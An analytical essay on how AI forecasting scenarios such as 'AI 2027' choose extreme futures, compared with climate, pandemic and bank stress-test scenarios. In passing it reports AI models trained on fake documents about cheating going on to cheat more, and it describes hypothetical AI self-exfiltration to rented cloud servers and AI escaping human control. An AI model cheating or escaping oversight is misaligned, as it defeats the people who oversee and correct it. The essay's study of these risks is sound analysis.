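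The effect may not be proportional to the amount of text, though. Tice and colleagues found that documents added near the end of pretraining had a larger effect on the model than ten times as many documents spread throughout it. They also don't know whether a fixed amount of text would be enough to influence a model regardless of how much other text it was trained on. And a text about a particular AI may affect that AI more than a general story does. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted by a commenter on Turner's post, an early version sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's own experiments on misaligned AI. Agent-4 is an invented model from an invented company, so a real model is less likely to identify with it.

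The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything its team writes "a drop in the ocean", and the calculation supports that. It also argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining. In an Anthropic experiment it cites, training Claude on fake documents that described it as a cheat made it cheat more, but even simple post-training greatly reduced the effect. Tice and colleagues' results fit this argument less well, since their models still differed a great deal after identical post-training. However, their post-training was simpler than leading companies' and mostly targeted other dangers, such as toxic language. Their tests were also multiple-choice questions, which can't show how a model would behave if it had real power.

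AI companies have far more control than scenario writers over whether stories about AI shape how models behave. A developer could outweigh anything Kokotajlo publishes by adding a million stories about well-behaved AI to its training data. Removing the frightening stories may be unwise. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers says they don't expect to recommend it, because models that had never read about misalignment would be worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers about the risks.

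### What happens when the date passes?

A scenario can also affect how people respond to later warnings. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, readers may lose some trust in the AI Futures Project and in other people who warn about AI.

How much trust readers should lose in the forecasters depends on what they think the forecasters predicted. Suppose a reader considers the forecasters equally likely to be reliable or to be alarmists whose predicted events fail to happen on time 98% of the time. If she thought they gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, her trust should fall only from 50% to 45% when it doesn't arrive, because reliable forecasters would also see it fail to arrive 80% of the time. If she took the title as a 90% prediction, her trust should fall to 9%. In that case the forecasters lose most of their credibility for a claim they never made, which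 is a good reason to put the probability next to the date.

Repeated warnings can reduce trust further. After three separate 20% warnings about events that don't happen, the first reader's trust should be down to about 35%. One success would then raise it to about 84%, but a warning about a catastrophe has to persuade people before anyone knows whether it is right. Real readers may also lose more trust than this calculation predicts, especially if they paid for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

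A failed prediction of catastrophe can discredit later warnings from other people. Recht begins his case against AI scenarios with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Half a century later, Recht uses that failure as a reason to distrust forecasts about AI.

Forecasters can limit the damage by changing their dates before events force them to. Sarma and colleagues call Kokotajlo's move to later dates a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* still described him as influential, mainly because of his 2021 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and reported that progress had been slower than they expected. Huang's interviewer had expected the *AI 2027* team to explain away any failed prediction instead, by saying the general trend still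 held.

They also made some bets. Diego Basch, an early sceptic, will pay them $100 if AI reaches their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and they will pay him $100 if it doesn't. They can still win if AI doesn't reach it until 2028. They agreed on a judge in advance. The even odds suggest that in spring 2025 the team thought AI would more likely than not reach the milestone by that deadline, which is a much clearer claim than the year in the title.

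## What happened when other fields concentrated on severe scenarios?

*AI 2027* is too recent for anyone to know its long-term effects, but other fields have published severe scenarios for decades. Climate researchers wrote a worst case that many of its users came to treat as the expected future. Epidemiologists advising the British government left a milder virus out of their scenarios in December 2021 and had to defend the omission in public. American bank supervisors write a severe recession scenario every year, which seems to cause much less confusion.

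### A worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate modellers need an assumption about future greenhouse gases to project temperatures. The IPCC's fifth assessment report used four sets of assumptions, called Representative Concentration Pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold.

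Researchers published RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions scenario, in 2011, after a decade in which global emissions had risen by 30%. It represented roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). Other scenarios without such policy had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, a much milder pathway.

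Many people nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and his co-authors attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who write emissions scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The label can lead people to overestimate what climate policy would achieve. A South Korean policy study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, describes RCP8.5 as the result of current emissions continuing. It estimates the effect of climate policy by comparing 4.8°C of warming in RCP8.5 with 2.8°C in RCP4.5, a difference of 2°C. But Hausfather and his co-authors put the average scenario without climate policy at about 3.5°C, and against that baseline the same policy would prevent well under half as much warming.

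RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, account for roughly half of scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the last two IPCC assessments, according to *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022). A later analysis, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5 well below 1%. To estimate expected damage, readers should therefore give each mention a weight of at most one-fiftieth (a 1% probability divided by a 50% share of mentions). The IPCC gave no likelihoods for the scenarios, so readers had no official weights to apply.

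Some of this oversampling had a good scientific reason. The effects of strong heating are easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. For the same reason, modellers need more simulations to see a difference between two low-emissions scenarios. A scientist who wants to know how rainfall responds to warming can learn a great deal from RCP8.5 without believing it will happen. It becomes a problem when a city engineer reads the result as a prediction of rainfall in 2090.

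In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) told climate researchers to stop using the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would make for better policy, and thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Other researchers had questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal to make the scenario possible.

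In August 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, and that it best matched the emissions projected to mid-century under current and stated policies. They considered this earlier period more relevant because decisions about flood defences or farming are usually made with the next thirty years in mind, rather than the next eighty. They wrote, "If RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it" (quoted in Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*).

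But a close match over fifteen years is weak evidence about the rest of the century. If emissions grow by 2% a year in one scenario and 1.5% in another, their cumulative totals differ by less than 4% after 15 years, but annual emissions in the first are about 60% higher after 95 years. A small error in measuring past emissions, or a small difference in what one counts, could therefore change which scenario fits best. Schwalm and his co-authors have a better case for using RCP8.5 to study 2040 than to study 2100.

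The same caution applies to *AI 2027*. Many slower futures begin with the same steps, so a reader can't infer much about the ending from how well the opening months match events.

### The complaint that severe warming is neglected

Other researchers think climate scientists pay too little attention to disaster. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, call the possibility that climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They cite the IPCC's observation that few studies estimate the total global impact of warming of 3°C or more. They attribute this neglect to the focus on international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a scientific culture of avoiding drama, and the difficulty of studying how one crisis sets off another.

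*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) counted mentions of temperature rises in IPCC reports. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth and sixth concentrated considerably more on warming below 2°C, even though Jehn and colleagues consider warming above 2°C more likely on current trends.

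Burgess and his co-authors replied that scientists already study catastrophic scenarios a great deal, and that calls for more could crowd out work on likelier futures. They cited the large share of mentions that go to the emissions scenarios RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that an emissions scenario isn't a study of catastrophe, because a disaster also depends on how the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, how fragile societies are, and how people react. Even if emissions and these four other factors each had an independent 99% chance of turning out well, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one didn't.

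Both counts can be right. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 counts toward Burgess's total, but it may contain nothing about famine, war or the collapse of a government. Climate science could therefore have too many studies that assume extreme emissions and too few that work out how a catastrophe would unfold. AI writing may have a similar gap. The critics may be right that too many stories include an AI takeover, and Lifland may also be right that people who discuss one rarely work out what it would look like.

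The two sides also disagree about how frightening scenarios affect politics. Burgess and his co-authors argue that false predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, which caused up to 100 million coerced abortions. Kemp and his co-authors point to "nuclear winter", the prediction that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, which strengthened support for disarmament in the 1980s. These examples suggest that the remedy people attach to a scenario matters at least as much as its severity. Unlike forced sterilisation, building fewer weapons would have been sensible even if the prediction behind it had overstated the danger.

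### How climate modellers now treat the high end

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 to have "become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model:

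| Highest scenario | When researchers published or completed it | Median warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2000 | 4.6°C |
| RCP8.5 | 2011 | 4.9°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2015–17 | 4.6°C |
| High | 2026 | 3.3°C |

Van Vuuren and his co-authors still don't give probabilities, because estimating them takes subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. But they now give readers more help. They name each scenario after its emissions, as in "High", "Medium" and "Very Low", and drop the scenarios with no climate policy. They say High has emissions "as high as plausible" and expect people to consider it less likely than the middle scenarios. Medium continues the policies in force in 2025, which gives readers a fixed point of comparison, although its designers warn against treating it as the most likely future.

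Some people think they should have gone further. AEI's *The apocalypse machine rolls on* quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who found the rise in emissions in a draft of High hard to justify. High assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies and that clean energy spreads more slowly. Whether that is plausible depends partly on future elections, which climate modellers have no special ability to predict.

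Lower emissions don't rule out severe warming either. The High scenario has a 5–95% warming range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C in 2100, because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. If its emissions continue as the modellers assume, its warming by 2150 roughly matches that of RCP8.5 in 2100. Someone planning for a bad outcome can therefore combine moderate emissions with an unusually sensitive climate, without assuming a fivefold increase in coal use.

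Replacing the old worst case led to a political attack. President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RCP8.5's designers hadn't predicted that it would happen, but so many people had called it business as usual that the accusation was easy to make. Some defenders made the opposite mistake and credited climate policy with the whole drop in projected warming. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than in the old worst case, and Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that to real progress. The rest comes from starting with a scenario that was never likely.

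Replacing RCP8.5 took fifteen years, partly because years of further work depend on each generation of scenarios. Energy modellers write the emissions scenarios, climate modellers run them on expensive computers, and only then can other researchers use the results to study crops or floods. Researchers who wanted their findings to be comparable with earlier ones had a reason to keep using the old scenario even after they stopped believing in it.

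### The missing mild scenario for Omicron

On December 7, 2021, Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) warned that Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, was spreading rapidly. Hospital admissions would soon follow, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), and ministers would need to consider restrictions urgently if they wanted to reduce the risk of unsustainable pressure on hospitals.

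Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick estimated what might happen under different restrictions and assumptions about the virus. Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, summarised the range in the published papers as 200 to 6,000 deaths a day, depending on how many more restrictions the government imposed. A year later, he gave the range without further action as 600 to 6,000.

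The investment bank JP Morgan had noticed that LSHTM assumed Omicron was as dangerous as the previous variant, Delta, in every scenario, including the optimistic ones. Early data from South Africa suggested that Omicron was milder. Nelson raised this with Graham Medley, an LSHTM professor who chaired the government's modelling committee, and recounts the exchange in The Spectator Australia's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* (2021). Medley replied that "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made", according to City AM's *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*.

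This resembles the argument for concentrating on extreme AI futures. A mild wave that calls for no new restrictions scores zero on the planner's test if the current plan is to add none. Medley's answer follows from the same reasoning and is sensible advice about where a modeller with two weeks should spend her time.

It is bad advice about which scenarios a minister should see when choosing. Suppose new restrictions would cost 3 units, prevent 10 units of harm in a severe wave, and prevent 1 in a mild one:

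| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that restrictions prevent | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of restrictions | 3 | 3 |
| Net result | +7 | −2 |

Restrictions are worthwhile if the chance of a severe wave is above 2/9, or about 22%. A minister who sees ten severe scenarios finds restrictions worthwhile in all ten and sees no sign that they could do more harm than good. He also needs to see the mild wave, which requires no new action, because restrictions would be a mistake in that case. Similarly, a minister deciding whether to halt AI training for a year needs at least one scenario in which halting it would be the wrong choice.

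The modellers had a good reply to part of the criticism. Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) explained in *Omicron scenarios* on December 22 that when they assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta, they meant in people with no protection from vaccines or earlier infection. Omicron mostly infected people with some protection, so even in those scenarios a typical case was less severe than a typical Delta case.

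For example, suppose that 4% of unprotected people and 1% of protected people who catch either variant go to hospital. If half of Delta's cases are unprotected, 2.5% of them go to hospital. If only a fifth of Omicron's cases are unprotected, the figure is 1.6%, about a third lower, though the virus is no milder. JP Morgan's description was accurate, but someone who read it without this explanation would have thought the scenarios grimmer than they were. By then, the LSHTM team had also modelled an Omicron with 70% of Delta's basic severity, which would lower the figure in this example to about 1.1%.

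Medley and other members of the committee also replied in *The Spectator* that the worst case often gets the most attention, although it is only one of many possible futures. They wrote that ministers also weigh matters the modellers leave out, such as the effect of restrictions on the economy, and that policymakers in a fast-moving situation would rather have uncertain results now than precise ones when it is too late to act. Freedman, in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, called the row an unfortunate misunderstanding, but thought the way Medley answered on Twitter had left plenty of room for confusion.

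The cabinet met just before Christmas and decided not to impose a lockdown. Deaths across the United Kingdom peaked in January at under 300 a day, less than half the lowest figure in Nelson's range for no further action. Hospital admissions peaked at somewhat over 2,000 a day.

That doesn't show exactly how wrong the scenarios were, because some people who heard the projections may have helped to falsify them by changing their behaviour, as people might after a warning about AI. Two days before Christmas, the *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021) noted an apparent slowdown in the growth of infections. It listed several possible reasons, including that people were taking fewer risks before the holiday and that England had brought in limited restrictions. But a scenario with a much milder virus would probably have come closer to what happened.

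A year later, Medley told Nelson that the modellers had "obviously made sure that the people we were talking to did understand" (*How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas*). Nelson took this to mean that only some people in government may have known how the modellers chose their scenarios. Members of the public saw the published numbers without the same briefing, and the government might shut their businesses because of those numbers. Millions of newspaper readers can understand a scenario differently from the few advisers it was written for, who can ask what it leaves out.

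### A recession that supervisors don't expect

Every year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, calculates how much money the country's largest banks would lose in a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2026), says that the scenarios "are not forecasts".

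Like the supervisors, climate and epidemic modellers told people they weren't making predictions. The supervisors do several other things that make the statement easier to believe.

Bank supervisors publish an ordinary future, called the baseline, next to the severe one. Reg Report's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for '26* (2026) quotes a supervisor as saying that the baseline is in line with a survey of private forecasters. In the 2026 baseline, unemployment stays at 4.6% for most of the year and then slowly falls to 4.2%, according to the *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST) Baseline and Severely Adverse Scenarios* (2026). A journalist who might mistake the severe scenario's 10% unemployment for the government's forecast can find the expected figure in the same document. Both scenarios cover the same 28 variables, such as interest rates and share prices, so she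 can compare them line by line.

Supervisors also use the scenario to help determine how much capital each bank must hold. This year 32 banks had to take the test. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's risk-adjusted assets. Roughly, a bank whose capital would fall by four percentage points in the recession must hold about four points more than the minimum beforehand, so that it would still meet the minimum afterward.

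A bank's treasurer uses the severity of an imagined recession once, to calculate the fall in capital. This calculation doesn't require a probability, so it is hard to count severity twice, as a reader of AI catastrophe scenarios can.

FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that in the 2026 test, the banks had about $708 billion in hypothetical losses and their overall capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. These results won't have their usual effect on capital requirements, because the Federal Reserve (2026) voted in February to keep the existing requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models.

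The test still requires some judgement about likelihood. Supervisors have to decide, for example, that unemployment should reach 10% and not 25%. A harsher scenario would force banks to hold more capital, which could make loans more expensive in years without a recession. The choice depends partly on how bad a recession supervisors think is worth preparing for, which involves its likelihood as well as the losses it would cause. Supervisors limit their own discretion by following published rules for designing scenarios and by inviting comments on each year's proposals, so banks can object to a scenario they find unrealistic before the test begins.

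The test can also miss dangers that don't resemble its recession. Interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous year's, so some banks made smaller paper gains on their bonds and ended up with less capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). A bank's result can depend on a detail like this, just as Britain's pandemic plans depended on the assumption that the disease would be influenza. Passing shows that a bank could survive one particular recession, but supervisors would need different scenarios to learn whether it could survive a week in which AI agents shut down its payment systems.

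The evidence that these features prevent misreading is only circumstantial, since nobody has tested how readers interpret the same recession scenario without a baseline. Bank scenarios also have the advantage of being dull, and few people will share a table of 28 economic variables. Readers can judge whether 10% unemployment is normal because almost everyone has lived through a recession or knows somebody who has, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

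### Which of these conditions hold for AI scenarios?

| | RCP8.5 | Omicron scenarios | Bank stress tests | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the writers mean it as a prediction? | No | No | No | Partly |
| Did they publish milder futures with it? | Yes, three lower pathways | Yes, but at first none with a milder virus | Yes | No slow takeoff |
| Did they say which future was ordinary? | No | No | Yes | No, but they gave later median dates |
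| Did they write it for a definite user? | No, for many kinds of researcher | Yes, but the public read it too | Yes | No |
| Did the result have a set consequence? | No | No | Usually | No |
| How soon did they revise it? | After 15 years | Within days | Every year | New forecasts within months, same story |

The climate pathway RCP8.5 came with three milder ones, and people still mistook it for the expected future. Users wanted to know where the world was heading if nothing changed, and because the designers hadn't picked a pathway for that purpose, users picked one themselves. Bank supervisors answer the equivalent question in advance, with a baseline close to what private forecasters expect. Publishing a gentler AI scenario beside a frightening one may therefore do little good unless the writers also say how the two compare.

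An AI baseline would be harder to write because forecasters disagree so much. Economists may argue over whether unemployment will be 4.2% or 4.8% next year, but AI forecasters' median dates for human-level AI are decades apart. The climate modellers' latest solution, the Medium scenario, might be easier to copy because it requires agreement only on which policies governments have already adopted, not on what is most likely to happen. An AI equivalent could assume that current laws stay in force and that measured progress continues at its recent pace, and its authors could say plainly that it is a point of comparison. They would still have to choose which measure of progress to extend and over how many years, and those choices could change the projected dates considerably.

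*AI 2027* has some advantages over the older cases. Unlike RCP8.5, it came with numerical forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also published new dates several times in eighteen months, while climate researchers kept their worst case for fifteen years. But they can't tell readers, as the bank supervisors did, that the scenario isn't a forecast, because they intended it partly as one. They also have no equivalent of the 32 banks, so each reader had to decide what, if anything, to do about the story.

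## How does the answer depend on what a scenario is for?

Bank supervisors explain what the Federal Reserve's recession scenario is for, so a bank's treasurer knows how to use it. Most AI scenarios come with less explanation of their purpose. People who argue over whether they are too extreme often have different uses in mind, and a scenario that is a poor forecast can still be a good emergency drill.

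Writers write scenarios for five main purposes: to forecast, to help people plan for contingencies, to warn, to recommend a course of action, and to explore a range of possibilities. *AI 2027* was meant to serve several of these purposes. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted a realistic story that ran through to superintelligence, and thought it "kind of crazy" that nobody had written one. They also hoped it would reach a wide audience and help people who agreed with it decide what to work on. Kokotajlo, in the introduction that Manuel reposted, hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare for what's ahead".

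These aims can conflict. The surprises that Lifland thinks the story lacked would have made it more realistic, but they would have given critics more to attack. A forecaster would include them, while someone trying to persuade sceptics might leave them out.

### Forecasts

A forecaster should write extreme scenarios in proportion to how likely she thinks extreme futures are. High stakes don't justify writing more of them, just as the damage storms cause doesn't justify forecasting them on dry days. A single scenario can't show how likely it is, so if she writes only one, she has to state its probability.

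*AI 2027* is mostly a forecast, and its authors call it their "best guess". In a note on late 2026, they say their forecast is much better grounded up to that point than after it. Until then, they mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI in the story has large effects on AI research, and they consider the results far harder to predict. So nearly everything that makes the scenario extreme is in the part they trust less.

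The story also mixes the team's predictions on large questions, such as misalignment, with details the team knew were improbable. Readers can't easily tell from the text which is which. For example, the leak to the *New York Times* could be a prediction or an improbable detail.

The numerical supplements don't settle this, because the team used them in different ways. It forecast computing power early and put those forecasts straight into the story. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later, when the story's dates were hard to change. Lifland says they influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. Readers who see a model attached to a story will probably assume the model came first.

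Forecasters should therefore give readers a list of the claims they would bet on, with odds, and promise to grade them later. Kokotajlo and Lifland have done much of this, but mostly outside the story that people read.

### Contingency plans

Planners can learn from a scenario without knowing how likely it is. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. That description is enough for officials to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would need to get the computers switched off. If none of them can answer, they have found a gap in their plan.

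Severe futures are useful here because they put the most strain on a plan. But Mengesha and his co-authors want governments to choose capabilities by how useful they are across many futures and how cheaply they protect against the worst ones. A simple way to apply both criteria is to pair a scenario of the most likely future with one of the most dangerous, and judge every measure against the two. The pairs still include the hard cases that the RAND researchers recommend.

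Suppose a ministry uses this rule to consider four measures, with invented scores for how much good each would do:

| Measure | Likely future: AI slowly takes over office work | Dangerous future: an AI system escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| Hire technical experts | +3 | +20 |
| Retrain office workers | +6 | 0 |
| Rehearse shutting down data centres | −1 | +50 |
| Ban large training runs permanently | −30 | +60 |

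If the ministry considered only dangerous futures, it would rank the ban first and retraining last. If it considered only likely ones, it would reject the rehearsal. If it considers both, it can approve the experts and the retraining without discussing probabilities, because neither does harm in either future. The rehearsal is worth its small cost if the dangerous future has more than about a 2% chance of happening. The ban, judged on its own, is worthwhile only if that chance is more than one in three. Officials can save their arguments about probability for the ban, where the answer matters most.

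The dangerous scenario should be one that planning could still affect, because a planner can always imagine something worse, until she reaches a future in which no plan would help. If forecasters can't agree on the most likely future, a continuation of current policies can stand in for it, as in the climate modellers' Medium scenario. Even a ministry with two well-chosen scenarios could face a crisis that neither covers, as Britain did when a coronavirus arrived after it had planned for influenza.

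A planner can also tie her response to a trigger, so that she needn't predict when the dangerous scenario will happen. Some AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments", which specify what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Mengesha and his colleagues think governments could apply the same principle. But they note that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

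When planners publish a severe scenario, they owe readers its ordinary partner, as bank supervisors provide.

### Warnings

Concentrating on severe futures makes the most sense when the scenario is a warning, since warnings should help people avoid harm. The best subjects are dangers that the audience has overlooked and can still do something about.

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published a warning about the economy, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace office workers on a huge scale. Those workers spend less, and companies respond to falling sales by automating even more. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, falls by 38%. This would be a disaster for many people, but far milder than the race ending of *AI 2027*.

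According to the preface reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the aim was to model a "relatively underexplored" scenario and prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but large losses. That is a good reason to choose a severe future, but it weakens as more people write about the same one. The first story about AI causing a recession may alert an investor to something she had missed, but the tenth probably won't, and by then some other danger will be underexplored.

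A warning should include a rough probability. This may make the warning less exciting, but it protects the writer's credibility if the danger never arrives. Readers also need to know what would reduce the danger and what early signs to look for. Citrini's preface contains no probability, so readers had to decide for themselves how unlikely the story was.

### Recommendations

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors think governments should do. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research that would have produced superintelligence in 2030. The two countries find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause development when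 AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they don't allow superintelligence until 2040.

That future isn't extreme by the definition used here, since it contains no catastrophe and several years pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. It would still be very strange to live through. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

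Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Such a low probability would count against a forecast, but a recommendation is meant to raise the probability of the future it describes. Its value depends on how much it raises that probability and how much better that future would be than the alternative. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without the plan. Each percentage point the scenario adds to the chance of Plan A would then lower the overall risk by 0.01 × (50% − 15%), or 0.35 percentage points.

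For a reader who puts the risk without the plan at 2%, each added point could lower the overall risk by at most 0.02 points, which she might think far too little to justify international control of nearly every AI data centre. So even a hopeful recommendation depends on a forecast of what happens if nobody follows it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much.

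Alexander explains that the American government makes only wise decisions in the story, while everyone else behaves believably and sometimes tries to thwart it. This rule is sensible for a recommendation, because an author can ask her reader to act wisely but can't ask that of the reader's rivals. The plan assumes, for instance, that China might hide about 1.5% of its chips from inspectors and use them to train a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the story doesn't delay superintelligence much longer.

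A recommendation to a government should state its political assumptions, because someone could agree with every measure it proposes and still think no president would attempt them. A commenter on the announcement objects that the story assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the race with China by 2028. He also points out that it never considers the government taking over the AI companies.

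Readers also need to know what happens if people start the plan and then abandon it. Kokotajlo's team considered what would happen if the deal collapsed after several years. Both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and the race would resume at a higher speed. The plan therefore calls for them to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is also hopeful, but Lifland doesn't describe it as a plan. He says the team found it useful to assume success and ask what that would look like. *AI 2027* treats the race ending as more likely, and all its authors would agree that the characters in the slowdown ending couldn't be confident of surviving. Those characters had only a few months to make their AI safe, and it happened to work, so a government that copied them would be relying on luck.

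### Explorations

To explore the possibilities, writers should choose futures that differ as much as possible. A few extreme ones belong in the collection, but a second or third superintelligence story takes the place of something readers haven't considered. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains one extreme future out of five:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
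|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption and little economic gain |
| Open Frontier | The same | Considerable job losses, and many harms that security measures don't contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom in which people keep a role in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
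| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Rapid growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from misaligned AI |

The scenarios build on a 2023 set, for which officials chose five important uncertainties and two plausible but extreme outcomes for each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the most diverse and informative of these. This process did not match the number of scenarios of each kind to how likely that kind is, so the set does not imply that Take-Off has a one-in-five chance.

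Adding probabilities afterwards would be difficult. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five scenarios, or to move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can use them to test policies. A newspaper that reported the job losses in Transformation Economy as a prediction would therefore be ignoring any policies the government might adopt to prevent them.

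*The future of AI*, a European set from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions.

CFG meant its set of scenarios to show a range, but it applied the argument from stakes when it discarded some futures as irrelevant. Its researchers explain in their account of the method that they left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They left these out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. One of their endings does include smaller downloadable models that do little harm.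 But the set leaves out the future in which banning powerful downloadable models would be a mistake, much as the British modellers left out a milder Omicron.

CFG at least states what it omitted, so readers can fill the gap. It also estimates the size of the largest training run and how far AI automates AI research in every scenario, which makes a plateau easy to compare with a takeoff.

Both organisations are less careful about prediction. CFG decided not to say which of its futures were more probable, yet one of its main takeaways is that futures without disruption are unlikely. The British authors say that their scenarios aren't predictions and that likelihoods are outside the report's scope, but their key findings include that AI will keep improving and that the frontier market will probably remain highly concentrated. These claims may well be right, but a reader who has just learned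 that the scenarios aren't predictions may not notice that the claims are forecasts.

The scenarios in a varied set can also be less independent than they look. CFG consulted 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used the projections of computing power in *AI 2027* as a general upper limit for its own. If those projections are too high, CFG may have measured even its slower futures against the wrong limit.

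### How the purposes compare

| Purpose | Futures to choose | Does concentrating on extremes help? | What authors owe readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Kinds of future in proportion to their probability | Only if the author thinks extremes are likely | Odds, clearly marked predictions, and grades later |
| Contingency planning | The most likely, and the most dangerous that planning could affect | Yes, if an ordinary future comes with them | Both scenarios, and what would trigger action |
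| Warning | Severe dangers that people have overlooked and can reduce | Yes, until people have noticed the danger | A rough probability, a remedy and early signs |
| Recommendation | A good future, and what happens without the plan | Only to show what the plan would prevent | The risk with and without the plan, and its political assumptions |
| Exploration | Futures as different from one another as possible | No, beyond one or two | How they chose the set, and what they left out |

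### Do readers notice the label?

All this assumes that readers know what a scenario is for. Citrini's scenario does a good deal to make this clear. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and Askwho Casts AI, which produced an audio version, notes that it ends by returning to February 2026 and presenting the crisis as something people can still prepare for.

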